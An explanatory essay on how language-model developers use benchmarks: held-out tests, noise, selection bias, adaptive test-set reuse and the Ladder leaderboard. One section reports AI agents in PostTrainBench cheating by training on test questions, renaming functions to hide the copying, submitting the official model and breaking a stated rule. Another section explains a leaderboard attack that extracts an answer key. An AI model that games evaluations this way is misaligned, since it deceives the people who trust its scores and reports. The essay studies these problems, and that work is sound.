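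The two suites and the held-out tests together contain 43 tasks, and nobody can weigh that many scores separately for every trial. The team grouped the tasks by collecting 23,000 benchmark scores and putting two benchmarks together if they ranked models similarly. After some adjustments by hand, this gave six groups, including mathematics, code and science questions. A dataset meant to improve coding should raise the average of the code group, and a jump on one coding benchmark alone is weaker evidence. The team also dropped some tests that were too noisy to guide decisions, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models kept switching between mostly "yes" and mostly "no". (The next section deals with noise.)

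The choice of suite also shapes what the model will be good at, even if the people choosing it never touch the training data. When the team repeated its search for the best data mix with suites that focused on question answering, mathematics or code, each search produced a mix that favoured the ability its suite emphasised.

Ai2 has since released *olmo-eval* (2026), a workbench for running the same tests on successive checkpoints. It defines tasks separately from the harness, so a team can run the same questions with and without a search tool and change nothing else. It also reports the smallest difference between two scores that the test can distinguish from noise.

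A team can compare the answers of two checkpoints question by question. Suppose the old checkpoint passes 62 of 100 questions and the new one passes 63. The new one may have gained a single question, or it may have gained 13 and lost 12. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the results changed on a quarter of the questions, and the team should look at the 12 losses before keeping the new checkpoint.

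### Whether the gains carry over to unseen tests

A team that chooses data by its effect on a suite may end up with a model that is good mainly at that suite. Ai2 tested for this in an earlier project, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), in which it post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The team used a development set of evaluations to make decisions and did not look at scores on a second, unseen set until it had finished. For most skills, the two sets contain different benchmarks of the same ability. For mathematics, the development set included MATH and the unseen set included DeepMind Mathematics.

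Each model learned in three steps, first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program could check. Between the first step and the last, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 64.9 to 68.8 on the development tests and from 29.9 to 32.4 on the unseen ones. The 70-billion-parameter model's averages rose from 78.1 to 80.7 and from 41.0 to 44.4. The unseen tests are harder, so score levels are not comparable between the two sets.

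The averages hide large differences between skills. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 9.3 points on MATH but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, and they suspect the answer format was a cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Their models had learned to use LaTeX everywhere, which caused grading errors on DeepMind Mathematics that may account for some of the missing gain.

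They also say that for coding, the later steps improved performance on the unseen test even where the development score fell. Their figures support this for the larger model, whose score rose from 12.2 to 21.6. The smaller model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4, a difference of only about six problems on a test of 148.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they removed one source of training data at a time from the first step:

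| Training data of the 8-billion model | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH (development) | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without the persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without the mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows 25 kinds of precise instruction, such as a limit on length. Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD, which tests 52 new kinds. The persona data consists of synthetic examples, many of them about following such instructions. It accounted for 19.2 points on IFEval and none on IFEval-OOD. The mathematics data accounted for 8 points on MATH and 9 on the unseen test. A team that looked only at development scores would have judged both datasets successful, and the persona data more so.

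Every model they tested, including Meta's own, did much worse on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval, and they conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval. The drop alone is weak evidence, because some of the new instructions are harder, such as one that requires every word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The experiment with the persona data is more convincing because it compares two versions of the same model on the same tests.

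Ai2 continued to hold out tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's gains on development tests largely carried over to held-out ones, and urges all developers to declare which tests they hold out. For Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, Ettinger and colleagues held out four benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter base model beat its predecessor on all four, for example by 21.8 to 8.2 on the coding test LBPP.

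Comparisons with other developers' models are less consistent. On the mathematics tests that guided development, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 54.7 and Gaperon 8B, another fully open model, scored 16.9. On DeepMind Mathematics, which Ai2 had again held out, Gaperon scored 34.1 and Olmo 3 scored 23.7. This may have more to do with Gaperon's training data than with any weakness of Olmo 3, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the test chosen to measure an ability.

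It is also hard to keep a test held out when several teams work on one model. One of the four held-out benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, is also in the suite for Ai2's post-trained models. The midtraining team gave checkpoints a quick round of post-training and tested them on a suite of that kind, so BIG-Bench Hard may have indirectly influenced the team's decisions.

### What closed laboratories do

Lambert says that laboratories hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish scores on some of the public ones at the end. He thinks a good internal evaluation is useful mainly for its statistical power, the ability to detect small differences between training runs, so it can be valuable even if nobody outside the lab has heard of it. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *Building on evaluation quicksand*, he wrote that labs keep some evaluations independent as true test sets but do not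 disclose which.

His account is well informed, but he writes from outside the companies, and the number 50 is his estimate. The companies have confirmed only parts of his account. According to Interconnects, OpenAI has published some of its prompts and whole benchmarks, and Meta has documented how to reproduce its results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described tracking progress with data that is not public. Anthropic's engineering guide recommends capability evals as a hill to climb. This supports the general picture, but the guide is advice to teams that build agents. None of these sources lists which tests a closed lab climbed on and which it held out.

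Without such a list, outsiders cannot make the comparison that Lambert and colleagues made for Tülu 3. If a company reports ten scores, a reader does not know whether they are more like IFEval or IFEval-OOD.

### Loops run by AI agents

A language model can take over the researcher's part of the loop, proposing changes and deciding which to keep. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, does this to improve computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic scoring function. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far and asks for an improved version, then runs that version and scores it. It keeps good versions so that later proposals can build on them. Because the search draws on many different programs rather than a single current best, it is less likely to get stuck on a local peak.

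Anthropic tests its models on speeding up code that trains a small language model. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Running time is a good score for a loop because it is easy to measure and very close to the goal, as long as the grader also checks that the faster code still trains the model equally well. The ratio depends on how slow the original code was, so it does not mean that research at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor.

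*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task much closer to the work at Ai2. An agent has ten hours on one H100 chip, with internet access, to raise a small base model's score on a target benchmark. It gets no starter code or training data. It may choose any training method, but must not train on the test questions, alter the grader or substitute another model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations for each agent.

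In one such run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, a base model that initially scored 0% on HumanEval. The agent found a dataset of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with only 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that scored 28.7%. With less than an hour left, it trained on 30,000 examples and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3%. Claude usage for the run cost $4.62.

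The overall score is a weighted average over the seven benchmarks. The weight of benchmark $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the assistants that the base models' own developers released, and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the untrained base models. On a competition-mathematics benchmark the official models are ahead by 27.5 points, and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, by 83.5. A point in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much.

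| Who did the post-training | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Nobody (base models with examples in the prompt) | 18.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| The base models' developers | 51.1 |

*Selected results from Rank and colleagues.*

Opus 4.6 roughly tripled the base models' score, but putting a few worked examples in the prompt produces most of that gain without any training. Base models often fail these tests because they format answers incorrectly, and Rank and colleagues expect that teaching the format could bring scores to around 30. The agents also tried few kinds of change. They all relied mainly on training with example answers and spent their effort adjusting data and settings, in one case over ten versions of the same script. Only the Claude agents used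 reinforcement learning.

The agents could beat professional developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of function calling, while Google's official version scores 67%. But Google was building a general assistant, and nobody checked what the agent's model could still do besides call functions.

These scores are already out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results for three of the base models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised one of them, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5 to 36.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8. The official version scores 44.8. Other researchers have given the agents better procedures. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that organises its attempts to build a dataset as a tree and shares findings between branches. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training tasks in bulk, so that developers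 can train models to do this work.

### Cheating, and why the score limits the loop

Many of the agents in PostTrainBench cheated. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect each run's code and data, and they gave any run it flagged the base model's score. The model raised 23 flags across five of the agents added in a later round. MiniMax M2.5 repeated all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, ten times in its training data and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after several failures and submitted the official assistant instead. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

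GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the agent.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but the evidence for it is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower and had no flags.

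The researchers acknowledge that the judge can also miss things. The 89% on BFCL came from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test questions because the public copy labels them "train". The 89% run presumably passed inspection, since it kept its score, but it deserves more suspicion than the others.

Some of what PostTrainBench counts as contamination resembles normal development. Opus 4.6 looked at which BFCL questions its model failed and wrote training data for those failures, much as OpenAI advises companies to sort their errors and fix the common ones. But PostTrainBench's final test contains the same questions, whereas a company's next users bring new ones. Even honest agents ran into this problem. In the HumanEval run, Opus 4.5 scored its attempts on 150 of the benchmark's 164 problems, so it practically knew its final score before it submitted.

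Every loop in this section, whether people or agents run it, ranks changes only by score, so changes with the same score look equally good. Researchers can also consider how a model got its score, and nobody at Ai2 would have accepted a model trained on ten copies of the test. When an agent runs the loop unsupervised, there is no such check unless somebody builds it into the grader.

Testing changes faster makes the problem worse. Suppose one proposed change in 200 exploits a flaw in the grader and gets full marks. A team that tests 20 changes has a $0.995^{20} \approx 90\%$ chance of never trying such a change. An agent that tests 2,000 will almost certainly try one, and will keep it because no legitimate change can score higher.

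## Noise and the repeated use of one test set

Even if a grader has no flaw to exploit, a team that tests many changes will keep some that scored well by luck. A test has a limited number of tasks and a model's answers vary, so scores change even when the model hasn't improved. To judge a gain, the team has to know how much luck can change a single score, and how much more it can raise the best of hundreds of scores on the same test.

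### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model passes tasks of a certain kind with probability $p$, and a test contains $n$ independent tasks of that kind. The share of tasks that the model passes then varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which statisticians call the standard error. For 500 tasks and a model at 70%, it is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.0205$, or about 2 points. A score falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a measured 70% is compatible with anything from about 66% to 74%. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 62 has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a rise to 63 is practically no evidence of anything.

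Because $n$ is under a square root, a team needs four times as many tasks to halve the error. At a score of 70%, the standard error is 6.5 points with the 50 tasks that Anthropic considers enough for a start, and 1.4 points with Wei's 1,000.

The formula has two weaknesses. If a model passes all 20 tasks in a set, the estimated standard error is zero, although a model with a true pass rate of 86% would do the same about one time in 20. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If a test asks ten questions about each of 50 documents, a model that misreads a document will fail several of the questions about it, and the 500 questions may give little more information than 50 independent ones.

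### Repeated trials and paired comparison

A model can get a lucky score because the test happens to contain tasks that suit it, or because it passes tasks that it often fails. Repeated trials reduce only the second kind of luck. Suppose a model always passes 60% of the tasks in a set of 500, always fails 20%, and passes the remaining 20% half the time. The standard error of its score is again 2.05 points. The choice of tasks contributes 1.8 points and the variation between runs contributes 1.0 (they add as squares). Ten trials per task cut the 1.0 to 0.3, but the total falls only to 1.8. A team that wants to know how good its model is at this kind of work should write more tasks instead.

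Repeated trials are more useful for comparing two checkpoints on the same tasks, because a lucky choice of tasks raises both scores. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran the post-training suite three times on each of 14 models and computed how much each benchmark's score varied between runs.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 1.48 |
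| AlpacaEval (chat) | 1.24 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, 32 attempts per problem) | 0.54 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, 10 attempts per problem) | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.22 |

*Selected results from Ettinger and colleagues, averaged over the 14 models.*

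Some of these benchmarks are stable only because the team ran them repeatedly. With a single attempt per problem, the noise on AIME would be about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as large, or 3 points. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), LiveCodeBench was in the noisy group until the team ran it ten times per model, which was practical because the benchmark is small. According to the same textbook, technical settings, such as how many requests the machine processes at once, also shift the scores of models that reason at length. Evaluation accounted for 10% to 20% of the compute Ai2 used to develop the recipe for these models.

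When Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-weight model from 750 to 2,300 steps, the GPQA score fell from 58.1 to 56.7 and the MMLU score rose from 85.4 to 86.4. The noise in the difference between two single runs is 2.1 points on GPQA and 0.3 on MMLU, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise of one run. The 1.4-point fall on GPQA could therefore easily be chance. The 1.0-point rise on MMLU is smaller but more than three times the noise, so it is probably real.

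A team can get still more out of the same tasks by comparing results task by task. If the new checkpoint passes $b$ tasks that the old one failed, and fails $c$ tasks that the old one passed, the standard error of the difference in score is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. The tasks on which both got the same result drop out. Suppose the old checkpoint passes 350 of 500 tasks and the new one 365, a rise of 3 points:

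| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint on its own 500 tasks | 2.9 points | 1.1 |
| Same tasks, 40 gained and 25 lost | 1.6 points | 1.9 |
| Same tasks, 20 gained and 5 lost | 1.0 points | 3.0 |

Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors, in either direction, about 5% of the time. The rise is therefore unconvincing in the top row, borderline in the middle row and fairly solid in the bottom row.

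Comparing two particular checkpoints doesn't settle whether the change that led to the better one would help again, because training also varies randomly with the starting weights and the order of the data. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained the same models with three different random seeds and found that the standard deviation of scores between runs could be up to 2 points, even for their largest models. A team that trains one model with a new dataset and one without it can easily mistake a lucky seed for good data, however many test tasks it has.

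### The best of many variants

Suppose a team tests 20 variants of a model on 500 tasks, and none of the variants is an improvement. All have a true score of 70%, and each measured score has a standard error of about 2.05 points. The team picks the variant with the highest score. On average, the largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner's expected score is $70 + 1.87 \times 2.05 \approx 73.8$. The team would report an average gain of nearly 4 points from noise alone.

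| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, for 500 tasks at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants $k$ and is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$, but most of it comes from the first few variants. A company that tries several private variants on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best one gets an inflated score for the same reason.

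The table assumes independent errors, but the errors of variants of one model tested on the same tasks are correlated. If the tasks happen to be easy, all 20 variants score too high, which doesn't help any of them beat the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two variants, the excess due to selection is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it to just under 2 points.

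Testing each change for significance does not solve the problem by itself. A team might accept any change whose gain would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. If it tests 20 useless changes, the probability that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, again assuming independence. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to raise the gain required of each change from about 1.6 standard errors to about 2.8, and many real improvements are smaller than that.

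Picking the variant with the highest score is still sensible if the team has no other information about the variants, but that score is not a reliable measure of improvement. To measure its gain, the team can score the winner once more on fresh tasks and use only the new score. Rerunning the old tasks would remove any advantage from a lucky run, but not from tasks that happened to suit the winner.

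### Which tests let small models predict large ones

Running more tasks, trials and seeds takes more compute, and most decisions in a loop concern small models. A team therefore wants to know which benchmarks give small-model results that will also hold for large models.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 pretraining datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better results at a small size also gave better results at 1 billion weights, averaged over the seeds. They call the share of pairs that agree decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million weights need only about 2% of the compute, and they showed the right winner for about 80% of the pairs. The researchers also tried eight methods that fit a curve through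 results at several sizes and extrapolate it. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

The model size needed to predict the ranking varied widely between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, tiny models predicted it with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, required far larger models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions that Ai2 later dropped, no model smaller than a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model did better than guessing.

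Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain these differences with a ratio. The signal is how far apart a benchmark puts different models of similar size, and the noise is how much the score of a single model jumps about at the end of its training:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}) \,/\, \text{mean score of the models}}{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints} \,/\, \text{mean score of those checkpoints}}$$

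Suppose 25 small models score between 40 and 50, with a mean of 45, and the last few checkpoints of one of them also average 45, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ratio is $(10/45)/(0.5/45) = 20$. If the models scored between 44 and 46, the ratio would be 4, and the same variation between checkpoints could easily swap the ranks of two datasets.

Measuring noise this way takes almost no extra compute, since every training run produces checkpoints. To check that it is a reasonable substitute for measuring noise between seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more of one kind of noise generally had more of the others. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79, which means it accounts for a little over 60% of the differences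 in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

The researchers then tried three ways to raise the ratio. One was to average the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, which raised the decision accuracy of a 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. The gain is small, but averaging takes almost no extra work.

Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also helped. A selection of 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU had a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, so a larger benchmark isn't always better for this purpose. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to bad questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors in their answer keys were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7, so the evidence is weak. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark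 measures, and a team that cares about law shouldn't drop law because its scores are noisy.

The largest effect came from scoring models by bits per byte, the measure of how probable a model considers the correct answer:

| Benchmark | Ratio, ordinary score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, ordinary score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
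| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

*Selected results from Heineman and colleagues, for models with 150 million weights predicting models with 1 billion.*

These figures are less useful than they look to anyone who cares about the ordinary score. Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same measure for small and large models, so the right-hand column shows how well small models predict the large model's bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder question of whether a similar probability measure in small models predicts the accuracy of large ones. For code, using this measure raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. For the two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed near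 chance and passed 80% only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability.

The studies are not independent, since overlapping teams at Ai2 ran them and they share many models. Their main comparisons also stop at 1 billion weights, and *DataDecide* trained every model on the same number of tokens per weight. It is unclear whether the 80% would hold for a jump to a model a hundred times larger. Still, Ai2 used the method for Olmo 3. The team replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, and it dropped CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's output, from the coding average because its noise would have obscured the results of the other tests.

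### Overfitting through the scores alone

The best-of-20 calculation assumes that the team had all 20 variants ready before it saw a score. In a real loop, each proposal depends on the scores of earlier ones. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test set, and in the worst case it does far more damage. A simple attack needs no model at all, only a leaderboard that reports scores on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items:

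1. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50%, with a standard error of 0.5 points.
2. If a list scores below 50%, the attacker reverses every answer in it, so that 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The lists now score 50.4% on average.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the answer that most of the 1,000 lists give, and submits the result.

On a typical item, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are now right, with a standard deviation of about 16 across items. The majority is right whenever more than 500 votes are right. Since 500 is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average, the majority is right on about 60% of the items. The leaderboard shows 60%, but the true accuracy on new items is 50% because every answer came from a coin flip. The best of the 1,000 random lists would have scored only about 51.6% on the leaderboard.

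The attacker never saw a correct answer, but each score revealed a little about the answer key, and the vote combined this information. For $k$ submissions and $n$ items, with $k$ well below $n$, the excess is roughly $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{k/n}$. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) report in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the largest possible bias on a test with two possible answers per item is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so this attack is the worst case up to a constant factor. For submissions fixed in advance, the error is only of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the worst-case bias by 10, but multiplies the error for fixed submissions by only about 1.4.

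Voting among models is a standard way to improve predictions, and Feldman and colleagues note that their attack closely resembles common methods for combining models. An honest team wouldn't submit coin flips, but it takes a similar step in good faith when it combines the checkpoints that did best on a test.

They also found that more possible answers make a test harder to overfit. If each item has $m$ equally likely answers, no attack can exceed random guessing by more than the order of

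$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{n m}},\; \frac{k \log n}{n}\right\}$$

The left-hand term is the larger one only when $k$ is below roughly $n/m$. While it is larger, an attacker needs at least on the order of ten times as many submissions to reach the same bias on a test with 20 possible answers per question as on a yes-or-no test.

A real attacker can do better than this suggests, because a decent model already rules out most answers. Feldman and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, using 50,000 images in 1,000 classes as the test set. Starting from an existing model's predictions, they attacked only the choice between the classes it ranked highest. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack raised the score by about 3 points. For a multiple-choice test of a language model, the relevant $m$ is likewise the number of options that a good model cannot rule out, which may be as low as two. The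 relevant $n$ is the number of questions that are still hard for it, which may be only a thousand in a nearly saturated benchmark of 14,000.

### The Ladder

If scores give away the answer key, an organiser can protect the test by releasing fewer of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that changes only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. It works with error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, and for each submission the algorithm does the following:

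1. It computes the submission's error rate on the test set.
2. If that is lower than the error on the board by more than $\eta$, it rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and puts it on the board.
3. Otherwise it leaves the old figure on the board, and the participant learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

If the step is 2 points and the board shows an error of 30%, a submission with an error of 29% leaves the board unchanged, but one with an error of 27.4% changes it to 28%.

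The random attack fails against this rule. With a step of 1 point and a board at 50%, a random list changes the board only if its error is below 49%, which is two standard errors below the average. The next change requires an error below 48%. Nearly all of the 1,000 submissions therefore get the same figure back, and the attacker can't sort the lists into good and bad ones.

The proof uses the same idea. The error rate lies between 0 and 1 and every change lowers it by about $\eta$, so the board can change only about $1/\eta$ times, however often people submit. There are then few possible histories of feedback, and few different sequences of submissions that could result from them. A large enough test set is accurate for all of these at once. With a suitable step, the figure on the board differs from the true error of the best submission so far by at most the order of

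$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, so a million submissions are not much worse than a thousand. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

They built a version that sets the margin automatically by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant, and tried it on submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Its leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the trial shows only that the method does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

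The guarantee weakens if one participant can open many accounts, each with its own record of the best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts. The same presumably applies to a laboratory where ten teams each keep their own ladder on one test and share what they learn.

With a test of 500 tasks, a laboratory that used the Ladder throughout development would miss nearly all the small gains that hill climbing depends on. The Ladder is better suited to a held-out set, where a team only needs to check occasionally whether the model has really improved.

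### What happened on real leaderboards

Shared test sets have remained useful because people overfit to them less than the theory allows. The most direct check comes from Kaggle, whose contests have a public leaderboard and, like the Netflix Prize, a final ranking on hidden data. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

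Kaggle makes overfitting harder by limiting how often people may submit and, to some extent, how precise the reported scores are. Participants also know that the hidden part of the test set decides who wins, so they have a reason not to trust the public score too much, unlike a company that advertises its score on a public benchmark.

ImageNet had neither protection, and researchers used its test images for years. Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set by collecting new images from the same source with the same procedure. According to Feldman and colleagues, the best models still did fairly well on it. Scores on a rebuilt test can fall for reasons other than reuse, such as slightly harder images. Comparing how the models rank on the old and new tests helps separate these explanations, because models that led through luck and tuning on the old images should lose their lead on new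 ones.

Several things could explain why the worst case did not occur. ImageNet has many classes, and most researchers are trying to build a better model, which is an inefficient way to extract the test labels. The models are also similar to one another. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of the images. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 37.5% of the images. If they mostly fail on the same images, the figure might be 10%, which makes the correlation between their errors about 0.73. By the formula for correlated variants, choosing the best of 1,000 such models then inflates the score only as much as choosing the best of 13 unrelated ones. Thousands of papers on similar models may therefore have caused much less overfitting to the test set than one would expect from their number.

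There is less evidence for language models. Ai2 found that gains on OLMo 2's development tests largely carried over to held-out ones, which agrees with the Kaggle study, but the IFEval result in Tülu 3 does not. The results may differ because Kaggle's final ranking and the rebuilt ImageNet use new items of the same kind, while IFEval-OOD uses new kinds of instruction. A model can do well on new items of the same kind and still have learned something too narrow to be useful.

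The reassuring studies also describe loops that people ran, so the Kaggle result may not apply to automated searches. An automated search that tries 2,000 variants on a test of 500 tasks has $k$ four times as large as $n$, and the worst-case theory gives no guarantee at that ratio.

### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt helped develop the theory of test-set reuse and took part in the Kaggle study. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), is about why benchmarks work at all. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers put test sets on the internet, against the statistical rule that they should be locked away. He argues that benchmarks work anyway because model rankings tend to hold from one dataset to another, even though accuracies change between similar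 datasets.

The evidence comes mostly from computer vision. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet, and their ImageNet ranking transfers to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same. This is stronger evidence than results from a rebuilt test set, because the training data changed too.

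This is good news for a team that runs a loop, since it needs only a ranking to decide whether to keep a change. But the result doesn't extend to close comparisons, because the architectures in these studies differed by large steps, while two neighbouring checkpoints may differ by less than the noise.

One of Hardt's three reasons why rankings may be less reliable for language models is the cramming problem, in which a weaker model ranks higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. In the ImageNot experiment, all models learned from the same images. Hardt suggests restoring that condition by training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. The test then measures how well a model performs after that extra training, but a customer who uses the model without it wants to know how well it performs as is. A laboratory that compares its own checkpoints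 knows their training data, but it still faces the cramming problem whenever the change it is testing is a new dataset.

Another reason is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, in which no method of adding up the votes is free of defects. Suppose a ranking covers three tasks and gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads by 2 points to 1. Then somebody adds two weak models, C and D, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B is still best. A now has $3 + 3 + 0 = 6$ points and B has $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$, so B leads although neither model has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top models in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes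 when the tasks are more diverse. Averaging raw scores avoids this defect, but gives the most weight to the tasks with the widest spread of scores.

As models become more capable than the people who evaluate them, developers increasingly let models grade each other, and Hardt reports that these judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct the bias with a small number of human verdicts. But if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. For a team with 500 expert verdicts and a score of 70%, a model judge would reduce the standard error from 2.0 percentage points to 1.4 at best, no matter how many more answers it grades.

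## Using evaluations as training rewards

In a training environment, an algorithm uses the grader's score to make many small changes to the model's weights, which nobody inspects one by one. A lab can improve a model much faster this way than by choosing between checkpoints, but a flaw in the grader also does much more damage.

### Buying tasks for tests and for training

Labs pay more for evaluation tasks than for training tasks, partly because they rerun evaluation tasks far more often. Another reason, according to Stephen Yang of Mechanize, is that researchers have little time and can learn a lot from a few results, so they want a small number of clean evaluation tasks. A training algorithm learns far less from each attempt, so labs buy varied training tasks cheaply and in bulk.

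Yang's colleague Ege Erdil compares saving money on evaluation tasks to putting cheap tyres on an expensive car. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $1 in compute. A lab that runs an evaluation task 30 times on each of 300 checkpoints spends $9,000, so paying $1,000 for a well-made task adds only 11%. In training, a lab might use a task twice, with eight attempts each time, which costs $16. Paying $1,000 for that task would raise the total cost more than sixtyfold. The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any lab that reuses its tests much more than its training tasks.

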